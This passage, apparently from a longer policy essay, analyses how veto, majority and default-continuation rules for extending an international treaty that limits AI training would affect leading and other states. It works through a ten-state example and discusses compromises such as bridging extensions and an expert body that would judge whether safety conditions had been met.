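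This simple model, which comes from neither draft, links the two sides of the debate. A leader without a veto never loses more than *w*, its loss from withdrawing, by being outvoted, because it can always leave. If *w* is small, the veto is worth little to the leader and removing it does little to protect the agreement. If *w* is large, removing the veto protects the agreement much better, but the leader has a stronger reason not to join without one. It would be inconsistent to argue both that a veto is essential to get the leaders to join and that it makes no difference because they can withdraw.

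The notice period is the easiest part of *w* to adjust. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. A party could therefore respond in time if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent of the notice periods were shorter than four months. MIRI's draft has a much higher *w* because it requires longer notice and the surrender of chips.

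The blame for leaving may hurt a leading state less than opponents of a veto hope. Daßler and colleagues point out that a state that leaves under an exit clause has acted lawfully. It keeps its reputation for honouring its commitments, and the other members cannot lawfully respond by breaking theirs. A leading state can also use a notice period to bargain. However, threatening to leave is weaker than refusing to extend, because the state has to be prepared to accept the consequences of carrying out the threat.

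### An example with ten states

Suppose that ten states have a five-year agreement limiting AI training, and all ten have kept to the limits so far. States A and B lead in AI, and A is ahead of B. As the term ends, A wants the agreement to end, while B and the other eight states want five more years. A majority is six of the ten votes. An extension binds every party, as the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, but a party can leave by giving four months' notice and its reasons.

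| Rule | Result | Who is bound the next day | What A must do to be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority including both leaders | The agreement lapses | Nobody | Nothing |
| A simple majority | Extended by nine votes to one | All ten | Win over four other states, or withdraw |
| A majority including at least one leader | Extended, because B agrees | All ten | Win over B or any four other states, or withdraw |
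| Continuation unless both leaders object | Continues without a vote | All ten | Win over B, or withdraw |

Under the first rule, A also frees its rival, B, to resume training on the same day. This is a disadvantage for A, but A may accept it because it is ahead. The eight other states lose the agreement even though they and B wanted to keep it.

Under the other three rules, A has to leave openly. If it gives notice on the first day of the new term, it is free after four months and nine states remain bound. B could then stay or leave too. If B gave notice the day after A did, it would be free one day after A, and the two leaders would be racing again by the fifth month. Only the eight states that were never close to the lead would still be under the limits. These rules make both governments announce their plans and give them four months in which A might accept a compromise or B might offer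 one, but they do not prevent a race if both governments are determined to have one.

They would help more if A were undecided. Suppose A's president favours an extension but its legislature never votes on it, as the US Congress delayed the IMF's quota increases for years. The delay ends the agreement for all ten states if the extension needs A's formal consent, but A stays bound if the extension needs only a majority or happens by default.

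The last three rules give different results when the states divide in other ways. If both leaders want to stop, a simple majority can still extend the agreement by eight votes to two, and A and B must each withdraw to leave it. The extension would then have little practical effect, because it would limit neither leader. Under the other two rules, the agreement ends.

Suppose instead that both leaders want the agreement to continue and six of the other states want it to end. Under both majority rules it would end, because only four states would support an extension. Under the last rule it would continue, and the six would have to withdraw one by one. The last rule therefore favours the leaders over the other states, although it is also the hardest for a single leader to escape. Before signing, the six would have good reason to insist that withdrawal be easy.

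Requiring at least one leader's vote is a reasonable compromise, but it would not reassure A much. B is behind, so it gains from holding A back and will usually vote to extend. A could not block an extension unless B, its main rival, also opposed it. B would be in the same position if it later took the lead. Two states that were unsure which of them would be ahead in five years might therefore accept the rule. If A were confident of staying ahead, it would probably demand the first rule.

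The extension rule also greatly affects an agreement's chance of lasting. If each of two leading states independently objects one time in ten, both object together only one time in a hundred. An agreement that continues unless both object then has a 96 percent chance of getting through four renewals, compared with 43 percent if both must consent. The 96 percent figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because one of the two states may have withdrawn by then.

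### Compromises

One compromise follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gives the leading AI states a veto over amendments but not over extension. Other states could extend the terms a leading state had accepted, but could not add new ones without its consent. This should ease a leading state's fear of being trapped in an agreement that others keep rewriting. However, a leading state that expected its obligations to end after five years could still be bound for longer without its consent.

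The weakness of this compromise is that AI limits need frequent changes. A fixed limit on training computation gets looser as algorithms improve, so a leader could weaken the agreement by vetoing every adjustment. The parties could reduce this problem by writing a schedule of reductions into the original text. If better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the limit would have to fall by two thirds each year to have the same effect. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. A leader that wanted a slower schedule would need an amendment, which the other leader could block. But nobody can forecast the rate of progress reliably, and a schedule that proved too strict would make states more likely to withdraw.

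If the parties had not decided by the end of the term, a bridging extension would continue the limits for, say, six months. In the example above, A could not end the agreement immediately, and it would have to explain its position while the talks continued. To be useful, the extension must be automatic or need only a majority. Finke's two-year extension would depend on the parties agreeing to it, so if every leader had to consent, a leader that refused a full term could also refuse the two-year extension.

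Repeated bridges could become an indefinite extension that no leading state had accepted. The IMF's members have moved the deadline for their quota increase four times in this way, but those delays mainly postpone a change. A government held to AI limits by a series of six-month decisions might reasonably object that it had agreed to five years. The text could allow only one bridge, after which the agreement would lapse unless the required states agreed to extend it. This would give the other states about as much warning as a notice period, but would not save an agreement that a leading state was determined to end.

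Alternatively, the parties could require the leaders' consent only for loosening the limits. The limits would then continue by default, and neither leader could end them by refusing to act. OpenAI's proposal to other companies has a similar structure. As Constantin describes it, limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

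In treaties, the veto this rule creates favours caution, but a leading state may refuse consent for the wrong reasons. In the example, B gains from keeping A under the limits even after the danger has passed, and it could demand concessions before agreeing to loosen them. Finke sees a similar problem in making the end of the agreement depend on a joint AI project that must include a particular state, because that state could then keep the agreement in force by staying out of the project.

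An expert body could limit such refusals by judging whether agreed safety conditions had been met. Finke considers several conditions. One would require an AI system above a given level of capability to withstand a fixed amount of effort by paid testers to make it produce harmful output. Another would require a period without serious AI incidents, but a state that wanted to keep the limits could arrange an incident. The conditions that best reflect the danger tend to be hard to verify, whereas anyone can tell when five years have passed, but that happens whether or not AI has become safer to develop.

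The leading states might keep a veto over loosening the limits but have to give reasons for using it, and the veto could expire after a year unless the expert body agreed with it. This would make it harder for a leader that was behind to hold up loosening. But the expert body could then eventually release the other leader from limits that its rival still thought necessary, and a cautious government might find that harder to accept than an agreement that expired.
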